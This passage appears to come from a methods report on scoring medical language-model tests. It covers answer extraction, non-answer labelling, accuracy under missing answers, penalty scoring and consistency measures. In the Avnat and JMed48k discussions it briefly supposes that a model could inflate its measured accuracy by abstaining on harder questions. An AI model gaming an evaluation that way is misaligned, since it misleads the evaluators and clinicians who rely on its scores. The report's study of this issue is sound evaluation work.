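| GPT-4o, no rating in any of five replies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3, either problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals match the sums of the paper's counts for its seven question types. Each total is the number of questions with at least one buried rating, so GPT-4o's total of 98 could mean that 98 to 490 of its 900 replies at T = 1.0 had buried ratings.

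Higher temperatures mainly changed where GPT-4o put its rating. The analyst found ratings for all the questions where the program had found none, 67 at T = 0.7 and 98 at T = 1.0. An evaluator who relied on the program alone would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o's non-answers rose steeply with temperature.

Some true non-answers remained, because Pantanowitz and colleagues excluded a question only if all five replies lacked a rating. They also list the questions with one rating or none, which is too few to measure agreement. GPT-4o had two of these at T = 1.0, so at least eight of its replies lacked a rating. GPT-3.5 had 19 at T = 0.7, so at least 77 of its replies lacked one, but they excluded only one question.

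Small differences in punctuation can have the same effect. In one of La Rosa's examples, Qwen3-8B gave its final answer as a bold J, but the program looked for a J in round brackets and found no answer.

Looser rules, such as the last-number rule that La Rosa's program used for arithmetic, create the opposite error. The program used this rule to read 11% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies at T = 0.7 and 55% at T = 1.3. The apparent answer rate at T = 1.3 was close to 100%, even though about half of the replies had reached the length limit.

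Tian (2026) describes a similar error in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*. Seven models rated humans and AI systems from 1 to 7 in English and Chinese. An early version of the program that extracted the ratings recorded the Chinese for "a" (literally "one unit") as a rating of 1, even in refusals.

*ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, assigned a random answer whenever its program could not find one in the output. This hides non-answers because every output then appears to contain an answer.

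Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models. Qwen3-8B ranked first under a strict rule, but Qwen3-14B ranked first when the rule accepted more phrasings. They then gave each model its own reasoning back with the prompt "Answer:" and recorded what it wrote next. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points over each model's best extraction rule, but required an extra model call per output.

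That method is risky in a study of non-answers because it can turn an abstention or a cut-off reply into an answer that the reply didn't contain. An evaluator who uses it should store the new answer separately and keep the original label.

Evaluators need to check the outputs labelled as answers too, because a low rate of missing answers does not show that extraction works. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching with other grading methods on outputs from 36 models. Pattern matching understated Llama-3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23 points, but missing answers explained only about one point of this. Nearly all the rest came from replies in which the program had found an answer but failed to match it with the reference.

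### Pattern matching, model judges and human readers

Pattern matching takes almost no compute, but it is the least accurate of the usual methods. On multiple-choice questions, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that it correctly judged whether a reply was right 88.8% of the time, while a small classifier trained for this reached 97.7%. Using the classifier only when pattern matching found nothing raised accuracy only to 90.5%, because pattern matching often extracted the wrong text instead of finding nothing.

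The reference labels in that comparison came from another language model. Human readers agreed with 97.5% of a sample of those labels, so differences of one or two percentage points between the best methods mean little.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of detecting refusals. A list of typical refusal phrases agreed with human readers on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize refusals, agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude replies on which the readers disagreed with one another, which include many of the hardest cases. Phrase lists may do worse in medicine, where "cannot" often appears in ordinary reasoning, as in "we cannot rule out pneumonia".

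General-purpose language models can also recognize clear refusals well. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two model judges each reached a kappa above 0.89 with an expert on 1,540 replies.

| Method | Cost for 13,200 outputs | Correct verdicts on multiple-choice answers | Recognizing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Seconds of computing | 88.8% | 90.0% agreement with people |
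| Trained classifier | About 45 minutes on a laptop | 97.7% | 96.3% agreement with people |
| Language model as judge | 13,200 model calls | 95% to 99% for a 14-billion-parameter model | Kappa above 0.89 |
| One human reader | About 145 hours | 97.5% agreement with the reference labels | Readers agree with one another on 90% to 95% |

The laptop time is for the classifier that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained, which takes about a fifth of a second per reply. Language models are also cheap to use as judges. The least expensive ordinary language model that Freyer and colleagues tested cost about five cents per 1,000 questions. At ten times that price, 13,200 calls would cost about $7.

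The size of the judge model affects how accurately it judges replies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged only 50.2% of replies correctly, compared with 98.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models can still fail on unusual material. D'Amario and colleagues found GPT-4o's labels too inconsistent to use.

Classifying a non-answer seems harder than detecting one. Tian's final program and a human reader agreed more on whether a reply contained a usable rating (kappa = 0.93) than on the type of reply (kappa = 0.81). Most disagreements about type were over whether a reply was cut off, a refusal or a hedge.

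Keyword rules can be especially poor at this finer sorting. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, a keyword rule labelled 90.7% of the faulty single-answer questions as faulty because of weak wrong options, while an independent model gave 22.0% that label. The rule applied the label whenever the feedback merely mentioned wrong options.

Judges can also produce non-answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that up to 3% of judges' outputs contained no readable score, often because the judge graded in words or hit the length limit before giving a score. The evaluator should have the judge score the model's reply again, and must not count the judge's failure as a non-answer by the model under test.

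The best approach for the hospital is to combine the methods. A program can safely label replies that consist only of an option letter, a judge can sort the others using the definitions above, and people can check a sample. In Tian's study, 5,178 of 6,784 replies were little more than a single digit, so fewer than a quarter needed any interpretation. A larger share will need it when the prompt asks for an explanation.

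### Checking the labels at each temperature

Labeling errors can make temperature appear to change the answer rate when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions at both T = 0.7 and T = 1.5, but the labeling program fails to recognize 2% of the answers at the lower temperature and 15% at the higher one. These errors alone would make the measured answer rate fall from 88% to 77%.

A high overall agreement score can hide such a problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), two judges labelled refusals in six languages, with an overall kappa of 0.88. When native speakers checked one judge's labels, agreement was between 0.85 and 0.91 in most of the Indian languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Similarly, labels could be reliable at T = 0.7 and unreliable at T = 1.5, or a few awkward questions could cause most of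 the errors.

Two people should independently label the same sample of outputs, using written definitions and examples. They should see the question, the options and the reply, but not the temperature, the correct answer, the program's label or each other's labels. Blinding will be imperfect because incoherent text suggests a high temperature, but mixing outputs from different temperatures still helps. A third reader, ideally a clinician, can settle disagreements. The evaluator should report how well the first two readers agreed before the third stepped in.

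Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two reviewers label 100 outputs as answers or non-answers and agree on 94. If each calls 50 of them non-answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.88. If each calls only five of them non-answers, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.37. A low kappa at a low temperature may therefore result from non-answers being rare, so the evaluator should also report raw agreement and the number of non-answers.

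A second reviewer is important even if the first is consistent. Tian relabelled 68 replies a week later and read every rating the same way, but acknowledges that this does not show another person would agree.

In the hospital's test, the reviewers could check 50 outputs labelled as answers and 50 labelled as non-answers at each temperature in each version, or all of them if there are fewer than 50. That makes up to 800 outputs, which would take each reviewer about nine hours to read at the pace of D'Amario and colleagues' readers.

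The results can also be used to correct the answer rate. Suppose the program labels 72% of the outputs at T = 1.5 as answers, and the reviewers find that three of the 50 sampled "answers" contain no single answer, while 15 of the 50 sampled "non-answers" do contain one. The corrected answer rate is 0.72 × 0.94 + 0.28 × 0.30, or about 76%, with a margin of error of about six points.

If the check reveals a pattern of errors, the evaluator should fix the program and relabel the outputs at every temperature. The reviewers then need a fresh sample to measure the new version's accuracy, because the evaluator adjusted the program to fit the first sample.

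## Computing accuracy when some answers are missing

After labeling every output, the evaluator has to decide how to count non-answers. Meditron3-8B at T = 1.0 is a useful example because more than half of its outputs were non-answers, and the common scoring rules give it very different accuracies.

### One set of outputs, several accuracies

Of the model's 910 outputs at T = 1.0, 428 chose a single option and 482 did not. D'Amario and colleagues do not tabulate how many of the 428 answers were correct. The calculations here assume 141, or 33%, which matches the model's score under greedy decoding. The same rate gives 291 correct answers out of 883 at T = 0.3.

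| Rule | Calculation at T = 1.0 | Result at T = 0.3 | Result at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 141 / 910 | 32.0% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy when answering | 141 / 428 | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Accuracy with guess credit | (141 + 482 / 5) / 910 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| Range if every non-answer had been wrong or right | 141 / 910 to (141 + 482) / 910 | 32.0–34.9% | 15.5–68.5% |

Between the two temperatures, the model's accuracy falls by 16.5 points overall, by 6.5 points with guess credit, and by almost nothing when the evaluator drops the non-answers. The last result follows directly from the assumption. If accuracy when answering were only 25% at T = 1.0, overall accuracy would be 11.8%.

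Guess credit adds the points that blind guessing would earn on average. Each question has five options, so every non-answer earns a fifth of a point. With k options, the rule is

accuracy with guess credit = overall accuracy + (1 − answer rate) / k

On this test, a model that never answers would therefore score 20%, the same as one that guesses at random. The drawback is that nonsense gets the same credit as "I don't know".

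The range in the last row doesn't depend on any assumption about why outputs are missing. Its width equals the share of non-answers, here 53 percentage points, and collecting more outputs would not narrow it as it would a margin of error. The upper end is implausible for a model that gets a third of its answers right. To match its overall accuracy at T = 0.3, Meditron3-8B would have needed to get 150 of the 482 missing outputs right, or 31%. Given these figures, the model may have kept its medical knowledge at T = 1.0 but often failed to output an answer, or it may have become much worse.

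An evaluator can sometimes obtain the missing answers by asking for a best guess. *I-CALM* (2026) prompts a model to include its best guess in any "I don't know" reply. *The progress test of medicine* describes how medical schools in the Netherlands asked students to mark the most likely option wherever they had chosen "don't know", and reports that students get more questions right when they have to answer everything.

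Models may also do better than chance on questions they skip, as Ling and colleagues found on logic problems. Guess credit is therefore probably too low for some abstentions. It may be too high or too low for failed outputs, since the evaluator can't recover the model's best guess from a broken reply. The evaluator could rerun those questions with greedy decoding, but should report the new answers separately because they come from a different temperature.

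### Benchmarks that guess for the model

The grading programs of some widely used benchmarks replace a missing answer with a random guess. The program for *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the ten-option test that La Rosa used for the temperature experiments, searches each reply for two standard phrasings of an answer. If both searches fail, it picks one of the options at random. The program for *MMMU* (2023), a test of questions that combine text and images, also picks at random when a multiple-choice reply contains no valid answer. On open questions it marks such a reply wrong, so the same broken output can earn credit on a multiple-choice question but not on an open one.

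Replacing non-answers with random picks adds noise to the measured accuracy. For Meditron3-8B's 482 non-answers, random picks would produce about 96 correct answers on average, but usually between 79 and 114, which moves the accuracy by up to about two percentage points either way. Counting each non-answer as a fifth of a correct answer gives the same average without the noise.

Replacing missing answers with random picks also hides how often the model answered. A grading rule can even record an abstention as a specific choice. *ABCD* reproduces a search pattern from the *MMLU-Pro* approach that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the reply. In "I cannot tell from this history", that letter is the pronoun "I", so the program would record option I as the answer.

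### Skipped questions are rarely a random sample

Accuracy when answering reflects accuracy on the whole test only if the answered questions are typical of the test. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, on which a model is right 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it is right 30% of the time. If it answers everything, it gets 54 easy and 12 hard questions right, for an accuracy of 66%. The table shows what happens if the same model skips 30 questions, with guess credit calculated for four answer options.

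| Questions skipped | Correct answers | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy | With guess credit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 30 hard ones | 57 | 81% | 57% | 65% | 57–87% |
| 30 at random | 46 | 66% | 46% | 54% | 46–76% |
| 30 easy ones | 39 | 56% | 39% | 47% | 39–69% |

The model's true accuracy is 66% in every row. Accuracy when answering matches that figure only if the model skips questions at random. Guess credit comes close when the model skips hard questions, because the model would have done little better than guessing on them. Only the range includes 66% in every row.

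Medical models do not seem to skip questions at random. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" mean when they describe a medical risk. The questions imitated those of patients and varied in how serious the illness was and how anxious the patient sounded. The researchers counted any reply without a number as an abstention, a broader definition than the one used here.

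| Chatbot | Abstention, all 800 prompts | Severe illness | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an abstention by 4.63, and severe illness by 3.25. Anxious wording would therefore raise a 20% chance of abstaining to about 54%. If half of the prompts were anxious, only about six of ChatGPT-4o's 52 numeric replies came from anxious patients, so scoring just those 52 would mostly measure its accuracy on calm patients.

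The experiment shows that non-answers can cluster on a recognisable kind of question, and that the clustering differs between models. It does not show that models skip the questions they would get wrong, because it also varied wording and severity. These chatbots also date from early 2025 or before, and a patient's question about the word "rare" is very different from a licensing question.

### When the better model depends on the denominator

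*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025) compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 on 22,000 numerical questions, such as how often a disease causes a certain symptom. Most questions offered three ranges plus "I do not know", and both models ran at T = 0. The study defines accuracy as correct answers divided by answers given, excluding "I do not know". Its counts can also be used to calculate accuracy under the other rules.

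| Measure | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 14,005 | 21,215 |
| Correct answers | 8,583 | 12,038 |
| Answer rate | 63.7% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy when answering | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy with one-in-three guess credit | 51.1% | 55.9% |
| Range | 39.0–75.4% | 54.7–58.3% |

Claude 3 Opus leads GPT-4 by 4.6 points when accuracy is computed only on the questions each model answered, but GPT-4 leads by 15.7 points when it is computed on all questions. The models' ranges of possible scores overlap, so the counts alone do not show which would have scored higher if both had answered everything.

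A fairer comparison uses the 13,867 questions that both models answered. Claude 3 Opus got 61.2% of them right and GPT-4 got 59.5%, so most of the 4.6-point lead came from the models answering different questions. GPT-4 also answered 7,348 questions that Claude 3 Opus skipped, and the published counts imply that it got 51.5% of those right, so the skipped questions were harder, at least for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus would have needed about 43% on the questions it skipped to match GPT-4's overall accuracy.

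A small side test suggests that Claude 3 Opus could have raised its measured accuracy by skipping harder questions. Avnat removed the "I do not know" option from 100 of the questions. Averaged over four versions of the prompt, Claude 3 Opus got 59.25% correct without the option, compared with 64.25% of the questions it answered when the option was available. GPT-4 averaged 53.25% without the option and 55.75% with it. Neither drop was statistically significant, but both were in the direction expected if the models had been doing this. Six human experts also scored lower when they had to guess (78.2%) than when they could skip (82.3%).

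Yet answering rate did not significantly predict accuracy when Avnat compared disorders that each had more than 200 questions. The rank correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.12 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.43 for GPT-4. The reported p-values imply only about 14 disorder groups, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Because the test compares whole groups, it could also miss a tendency to leave the harder questions within each group unanswered. An evaluator should not treat a high answer rate on a topic as a sign that the answers are right, but the result does not show that dropping non-answers is safe.

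### How studies have treated missing outputs

A temperature experiment with GPT-4o shows that whether results look stable can depend on the denominator. Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, gave the model 996 summaries of clinical trials and asked how many people each trial had randomised. The model had to reply with a single number, or "null" if the summary gave no information. They used nine temperatures from 0 to 2.0 and scored only the replies that their program could convert to a number. The last column of this table is the product of the published figures, so its denominator includes every summary.

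| Temperature | Readable outputs | Within 1% of the true number, readable outputs | Within 1%, all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 2.0 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

Between T = 0 and T = 2.0, accuracy rises by 1.2 points among readable outputs but falls by 7.9 points among all summaries. Windisch and colleagues suggest that harder summaries were more likely to trigger nonsense, which left the easier ones to be scored. If temperature affected only whether outputs were readable, GPT-4o's accuracy at T = 0 would have been about 83% on the summaries with unreadable outputs at T = 2.0, compared with 95% on the rest.

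The evidence for this selection is weak. The 1.2-point rise in accuracy could be chance. In a second task, in which GPT-4o decided whether a summary described a randomised trial, accuracy among readable outputs stayed at 95.7% while the share of readable outputs fell from 100% to 93.3%. Checking GPT-4o's accuracy at T = 0 on the summaries that failed at T = 2.0 would test for selection directly and needs no new outputs.

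Some of the lost outputs did contain answers. One began with "849" followed by fragments of several languages, and the program could not convert it to a number. Under the labelling rule for clear answers followed by unrelated text, it counts as an answer of 849. The true answer rate at T = 2.0 was therefore somewhat higher than 89.2%.

Another way to handle a missing answer is to ask the question again. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, gave GPT-4 340 five-option questions from an exam in traditional Korean medicine. If it refused on the grounds that it was not qualified to diagnose, or that answering would be cheating, they discarded the reply and resubmitted the question in a new session. They marked a reply wrong if it chose several options or discussed them all without choosing one. GPT-4 scored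 66.18% with their best prompt, above the pass mark of 60%.

Resubmitting a question until the model answers it can give a different accuracy from dropping refusals. Suppose a model always answers an easy question and is right 90% of the time, but refuses a hard question in 80% of runs and is right in 30% of the runs where it answers. Ten runs of each question give an average of 12 answers, 9.6 of them correct. Dropping refusals gives an accuracy of 80%, because ten of the 12 answers are to the easy question. Resubmitting gives the two questions equal weight, so accuracy is 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. Counting refusals as wrong gives an overall accuracy of 48%, or 9.6 correct answers in 20 runs.

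For a test of knowledge, 60% is arguably the best of these figures. The method removes the bias from unequal refusal rates if the model eventually answers every question and its answers after a refusal are as good as any others. In a study of non-answers, the evaluator would also have to count every discarded reply.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, kept failures in the denominator when they tested temperature. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as two reported birth dates for the same person. A model succeeds fully only if it gives every verified version. Four open models answered all the questions at T = 0 and T = 1.0, and the share of full successes changed by at most 0.46 percentage points.

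Pan and colleagues kept failed outputs in the denominator and counted them against the model, so dropped failures cannot explain that stability. But they put wrong answers and failed outputs in one category, so an increase in one could have offset a decrease in the other, and the answer rate is unknown.

Excluding non-answers can be reasonable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures how often a model adopts a wrong option that the prompt attributes to some source. A refusal neither adopts the wrong option nor gives the right one, so the paper removes refusals from the denominator and reports invalid responses separately. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) excludes repetitive or badly formatted outputs because they came mostly from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and counting them as errors could have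 made the paper's method look better than it was. This second reason does not apply to a temperature study, where such failures are part of the result.

### Plotting accuracy against answer rate

Accuracy on answered questions is hard to compare between models or temperatures when the answer rates differ. A curve avoids this problem by showing a model's accuracy at many answer rates. To draw the curve, the evaluator collects an answer and a measure of confidence for every question, then removes answers starting with the least confident, calculating the accuracy of the remaining answers after each removal.

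In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard questions, a model whose confidence perfectly separates the two kinds has an accuracy of 66% when it answers every question, 81% when it answers 70% of them and 90% when it answers 60%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its accuracy stays at 66% at every answer rate. The slope of accuracy against answer rate therefore shows how well the model's confidence identifies its mistakes.

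Researchers often plot the error rate instead of accuracy against the answer rate and call the result a risk–coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* summarises the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, and also compares methods at matched answer rates. The matched comparison is easier to interpret, since the area also reflects answer rates that nobody would accept in practice.

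The confidence measure could be the probability of the chosen letter, which Machcha and colleagues extracted from their models. They use "coverage" to mean how often a set of plausible options contains the correct one, not the share of questions the model answers, and their target is at least 90%.

Agreement between repeated runs can also be used to decide which questions to answer. At T = 0.3, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B picked the same option in all ten runs on 25 of D'Amario and colleagues' 91 questions, and it was right on 14 of them. Answering only those 25 questions would give an answer rate of 27% and an accuracy of 56%, compared with 35% accuracy on all questions under greedy decoding. Agreement therefore helps to select correct answers for this model, although 11 of the 25 unanimous answers were wrong.

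An evaluator can use such a curve to judge the non-answers at high temperatures. Each high temperature gives one point, such as Meditron3-8B's answer rate of 47% with an assumed accuracy of 33%. The evaluator can draw the curve for a low temperature and read off the accuracy at the same 47% answer rate. If it is 45%, withholding the least confident low-temperature answers would have worked better than raising the temperature, which removed correct and incorrect answers alike. If the high-temperature point lies on the curve, the non-answers worked about as well as withholding answers by confidence.

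The ranking of current models can reverse depending on whether abstentions are excluded or counted as wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on Arctic science questions with an abstention option, and removed the correct option from half of the questions. On the intact questions, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Its published scores imply that it got about 92% of the rest right, so its accuracy is 34% if abstentions count as wrong. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol hardly ever abstained, and its scores imply an accuracy of about 58% by either measure. Whether abstaining as often as Astra is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

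### Penalties for wrong answers

Penalty scoring puts a number on that harm. The model gets +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero, and answering therefore beats abstaining, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty (λ) | Confidence above which answering pays |
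|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

On 100 intact Arctic questions, Astra would give about 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while Sol would give about 58 right and 41 wrong. Sol scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty (58 to 34), but Astra scores higher if each one loses a point (31 to 17). They tie at a penalty of about 0.63 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 39% confident.

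*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends writing such a rule into the prompt. Its version states a confidence threshold t and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t), which is the same rule in another form. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. The prompt in *I-CALM* gives +1 for a correct answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above 70%.

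Stating the rule matters because a model cannot adjust to a penalty that the prompt does not mention. An evaluator can still apply several penalties to the same counts afterwards without rerunning the model. Those scores show how useful the outputs would be to someone who weighs errors that way, but not whether the model could have followed the rule.

Medical schools have long penalized wrong answers. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes a Dutch test in which a wrong answer loses 1 / (k − 1) points on a question with k options, or a quarter of a point with five. For this penalty, the formula for λ gives a threshold for answering of 1/k, so blind guessing scores zero on average and any partial knowledge makes answering worthwhile.

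If every question has k options, the average score with this penalty is (kG − 1) / (k − 1), where G is the accuracy with guess credit, so the penalty and guess credit rank models identically. For Meditron3-8B at T = 1.0, the formula gives (5 × 0.261 − 1) / 4, or 7.6%, the same result as subtracting a quarter of a point for each of the 287 wrong answers.

According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, when students are penalized for wrong answers, those who dislike risk tend to mark "don't know" even when they have partial knowledge, while bolder students answer anyway. Their scores therefore depend on their attitude to risk as well as their knowledge. Models' scores could be affected in a similar way, because how often models abstain varies with the wording of the prompt.

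A larger penalty for wrong answers can raise a model's score even as it answers far fewer questions. With λ = 1, Meditron3-8B scores (291 − 592) / 910, or −33%, at T = 0.3 and (141 − 287) / 910, or −16%, at T = 1.0. Its average answer loses points at this penalty, so its score improves when it produces nonsense instead of an answer. The score is higher at T = 1.0 than at T = 0.3 for any λ above about 0.49.

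*Why Language Models Hallucinate* leaves nonsensical text out of its analysis because leading models rarely produce it, but this no longer holds at high temperatures. One remedy is to score only abstentions as 0 and give failed outputs the full penalty. Meditron3-8B would then score −36% at T = 0.3 and −69% at T = 1.0 if all its non-answers were failures. If none of the 482 non-answers at T = 1.0 were failures, its score at that temperature would be −16%.

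### Which rule suits which purpose

When a model is compared with human exam candidates, both should be scored by the same rule. Most exams give no credit for a blank, so overall accuracy is the natural choice. *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese licensing questions for several health professions, counts refusals and unreadable outputs as wrong, on the grounds that a model could otherwise raise its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions.

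That argument holds for intact questions, but the exam rule can penalise good behaviour when a question is defective. When *JMed48k* removed the images from questions that needed them, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. The exam rule gives this response zero, the same score as a confidently invented answer.

In clinical use, what happens after a non-answer matters more. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on current Australian clinical policy, sorts replies into correct, declined and confidently wrong. Its main measure of safety is the share of confident errors, because a person can take over a declined question but may never notice a confident error. A hospital with staff to handle declined questions can use accuracy when answering to judge how far to trust the answers clinicians see, and the answer rate to estimate how much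 work remains for staff.

The share of confident errors is misleading by itself. For Meditron3-8B, it would fall from 65% of outputs at T = 0.3 to 32% at T = 1.0, but only because the model answered half as often. The hospital would have fewer errors to catch, but still only about a third of the answers would be right, and staff would have to answer 53% of the questions themselves. The software would also have to recognise failed outputs to send them to staff, which is harder when a fluent reply contradicts itself than when the model says "I don't know".

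Overall accuracy is a poor choice when the aim is to avoid punishing honest abstention. It scores abstentions and wrong answers alike as zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded replies as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt removes the incentive to guess. Clinicians can choose the size of the penalty, λ, by deciding how many correct answers they would give up to avoid one error. If they would give up three, λ is 3, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

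## Measuring consistency when some runs give no answer

Consistency scores also depend on how the evaluator counts non-answers, often more than accuracy scores do. Suppose an evaluator runs one question ten times, and three replies choose A while seven give no answer. A common measure of consistency is the share of runs that produced the most frequent result. That share is 70% if "no answer" counts as a result, and 100% if the evaluator drops the non-answers, because all three remaining replies chose A.

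Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of runs with the same result, varies even more. Ten runs form 45 pairs. In three of these pairs both results were A, in 21 both were non-answers, and in the other 21 one was A and the other a non-answer. If two non-answers count as a match, agreement is 24/45, or 53%. If the evaluator drops every pair that contains a non-answer, it is 3/3, or 100%. If the evaluator keeps all the pairs but never counts a non-answer as a match, it is 3/45, or 7%.

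| Results of ten runs | Non-answers match each other | Non-answers dropped | Non-answers never match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 7 non-answers | 53% | 100% | 7% |
| 2 A, 8 non-answers | 64% | 100% | 2% |
| 10 non-answers | 100% | No value | 0% |
| 7 A, 3 B | 53% | 53% | 53% |

If the evaluator counts non-answers as matching each other, a model that never answers gets a perfect consistency score. Three As and seven non-answers also score the same as seven As and three Bs, although only the second set contains conflicting answers. If the evaluator drops non-answers, a model that answers only twice in ten runs gets a perfect score as long as the two answers match. If non-answers count as matching nothing, a model that rarely answers scores as if its answers kept changing.

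The rule for scoring non-answers can greatly change a consistency score. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models on medical questions, each worded five ways. The temperature was 0, so the test measured the effect of wording, not sampling. The consistency score was the share of a question's five replies that gave the majority answer. Meditron-7B, a medical model without instruction tuning, gave no readable answer in 99.0% of its replies to 200 yes/no/maybe questions from PubMedQA. It scored 0.010, which fits a rule under which non-answers never match. If non-answers had counted as a category, it would have scored about 0.99.

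When the same model gave a readable answer on MedQA, it matched the majority answer for that question about 99% of the time. Its consistency score was only 0.761 because 22.8% of its replies had no readable answer, which limited the score to at most 0.772. The model's accuracy was only 30%, so most of its consistent answers were wrong.

### Majority voting

Evaluators often reduce repeated runs to a single result by majority vote. Suppose a model answers A in three of ten runs and gives no answer in the other seven. The result is "no answer" if non-answers can win the vote, and A if they cannot. If an option needs more than half of all ten runs to win, no option wins.

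Whether voting improves accuracy can depend on how the evaluator treats non-answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of runs and no answer in the other 60%. If the evaluator drops the non-answers, a vote over ten runs gives the correct answer 99% of the time, since one answer is enough. If non-answers can win the vote, the correct answer needs at least six of the ten runs, which happens only 17% of the time.

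Voting can also make a model seem more stable as it answers less often. D'Amario and colleagues counted the questions on which the ten runs produced no majority result. Meditron3-8B had 15 such questions at T = 0.6 but 9 at T = 1.0, where the majority result was usually a non-answer.

### Kappa with a "no answer" category

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers, corrected for chance. It can also compare two runs of a whole test, in which case the agreement expected by chance depends on how often each run produces each result.

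Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions twice. It declines the same 60 questions both times. On the other 40, it picks each option ten times per run, and the two runs agree on ten of them, the average expected from random guessing. If "no answer" is a category, observed agreement is 70%. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 40%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.50. If the evaluator drops the non-answers, observed and chance agreement are both 25% and kappa is zero. The apparently moderate agreement comes entirely from the model declining the same questions.

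Statisticians have studied this problem for human raters. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) found that treating missing ratings as an ordinary category gave heavily biased kappa values in many of their simulations. They recommend dropping items with missing ratings, under certain assumptions about why the ratings are missing. That suits ratings that were lost, but a model's refusal is part of the behavior being tested. An evaluator who drops refusals can't measure how consistently the model refuses.

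Kappa can be misleadingly low when two non-answers to the same question don't count as a match. D'Amario and colleagues compared two wordings of their prompt. MedFound-7B gave "Hallucinate or None" replies to 72 of the 91 questions with one wording and 56 with the other, so at least 37 questions received such a reply both times. The published match rate is only 5%, or five questions, so these pairs evidently did not count as matches. Counting them would have raised the rate to at least 46%.

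MedFound-7B's published kappa of −0.18 reflects missing answers more than conflicting ones. A negative kappa suggests that a model agreed with itself less often than chance would predict, and this value fits the formula with chance agreement fixed at 20%, the rate for random guessing among five options. The model chose an option under both wordings for at most 17 questions, and its choices matched on five of those, a rate of at least 29%, which is above the chance rate.

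### Withholding inconsistent answers

A system can withhold an answer when repeated runs disagree, as in the earlier example of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's unanimous answers. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked small models each of 1,273 five-option MedQA questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They called a question "sure" if at least nine of the ten answers matched. The table shows the results for the medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B.

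| | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single run | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| Sure questions | 88% | 60% | 61% |
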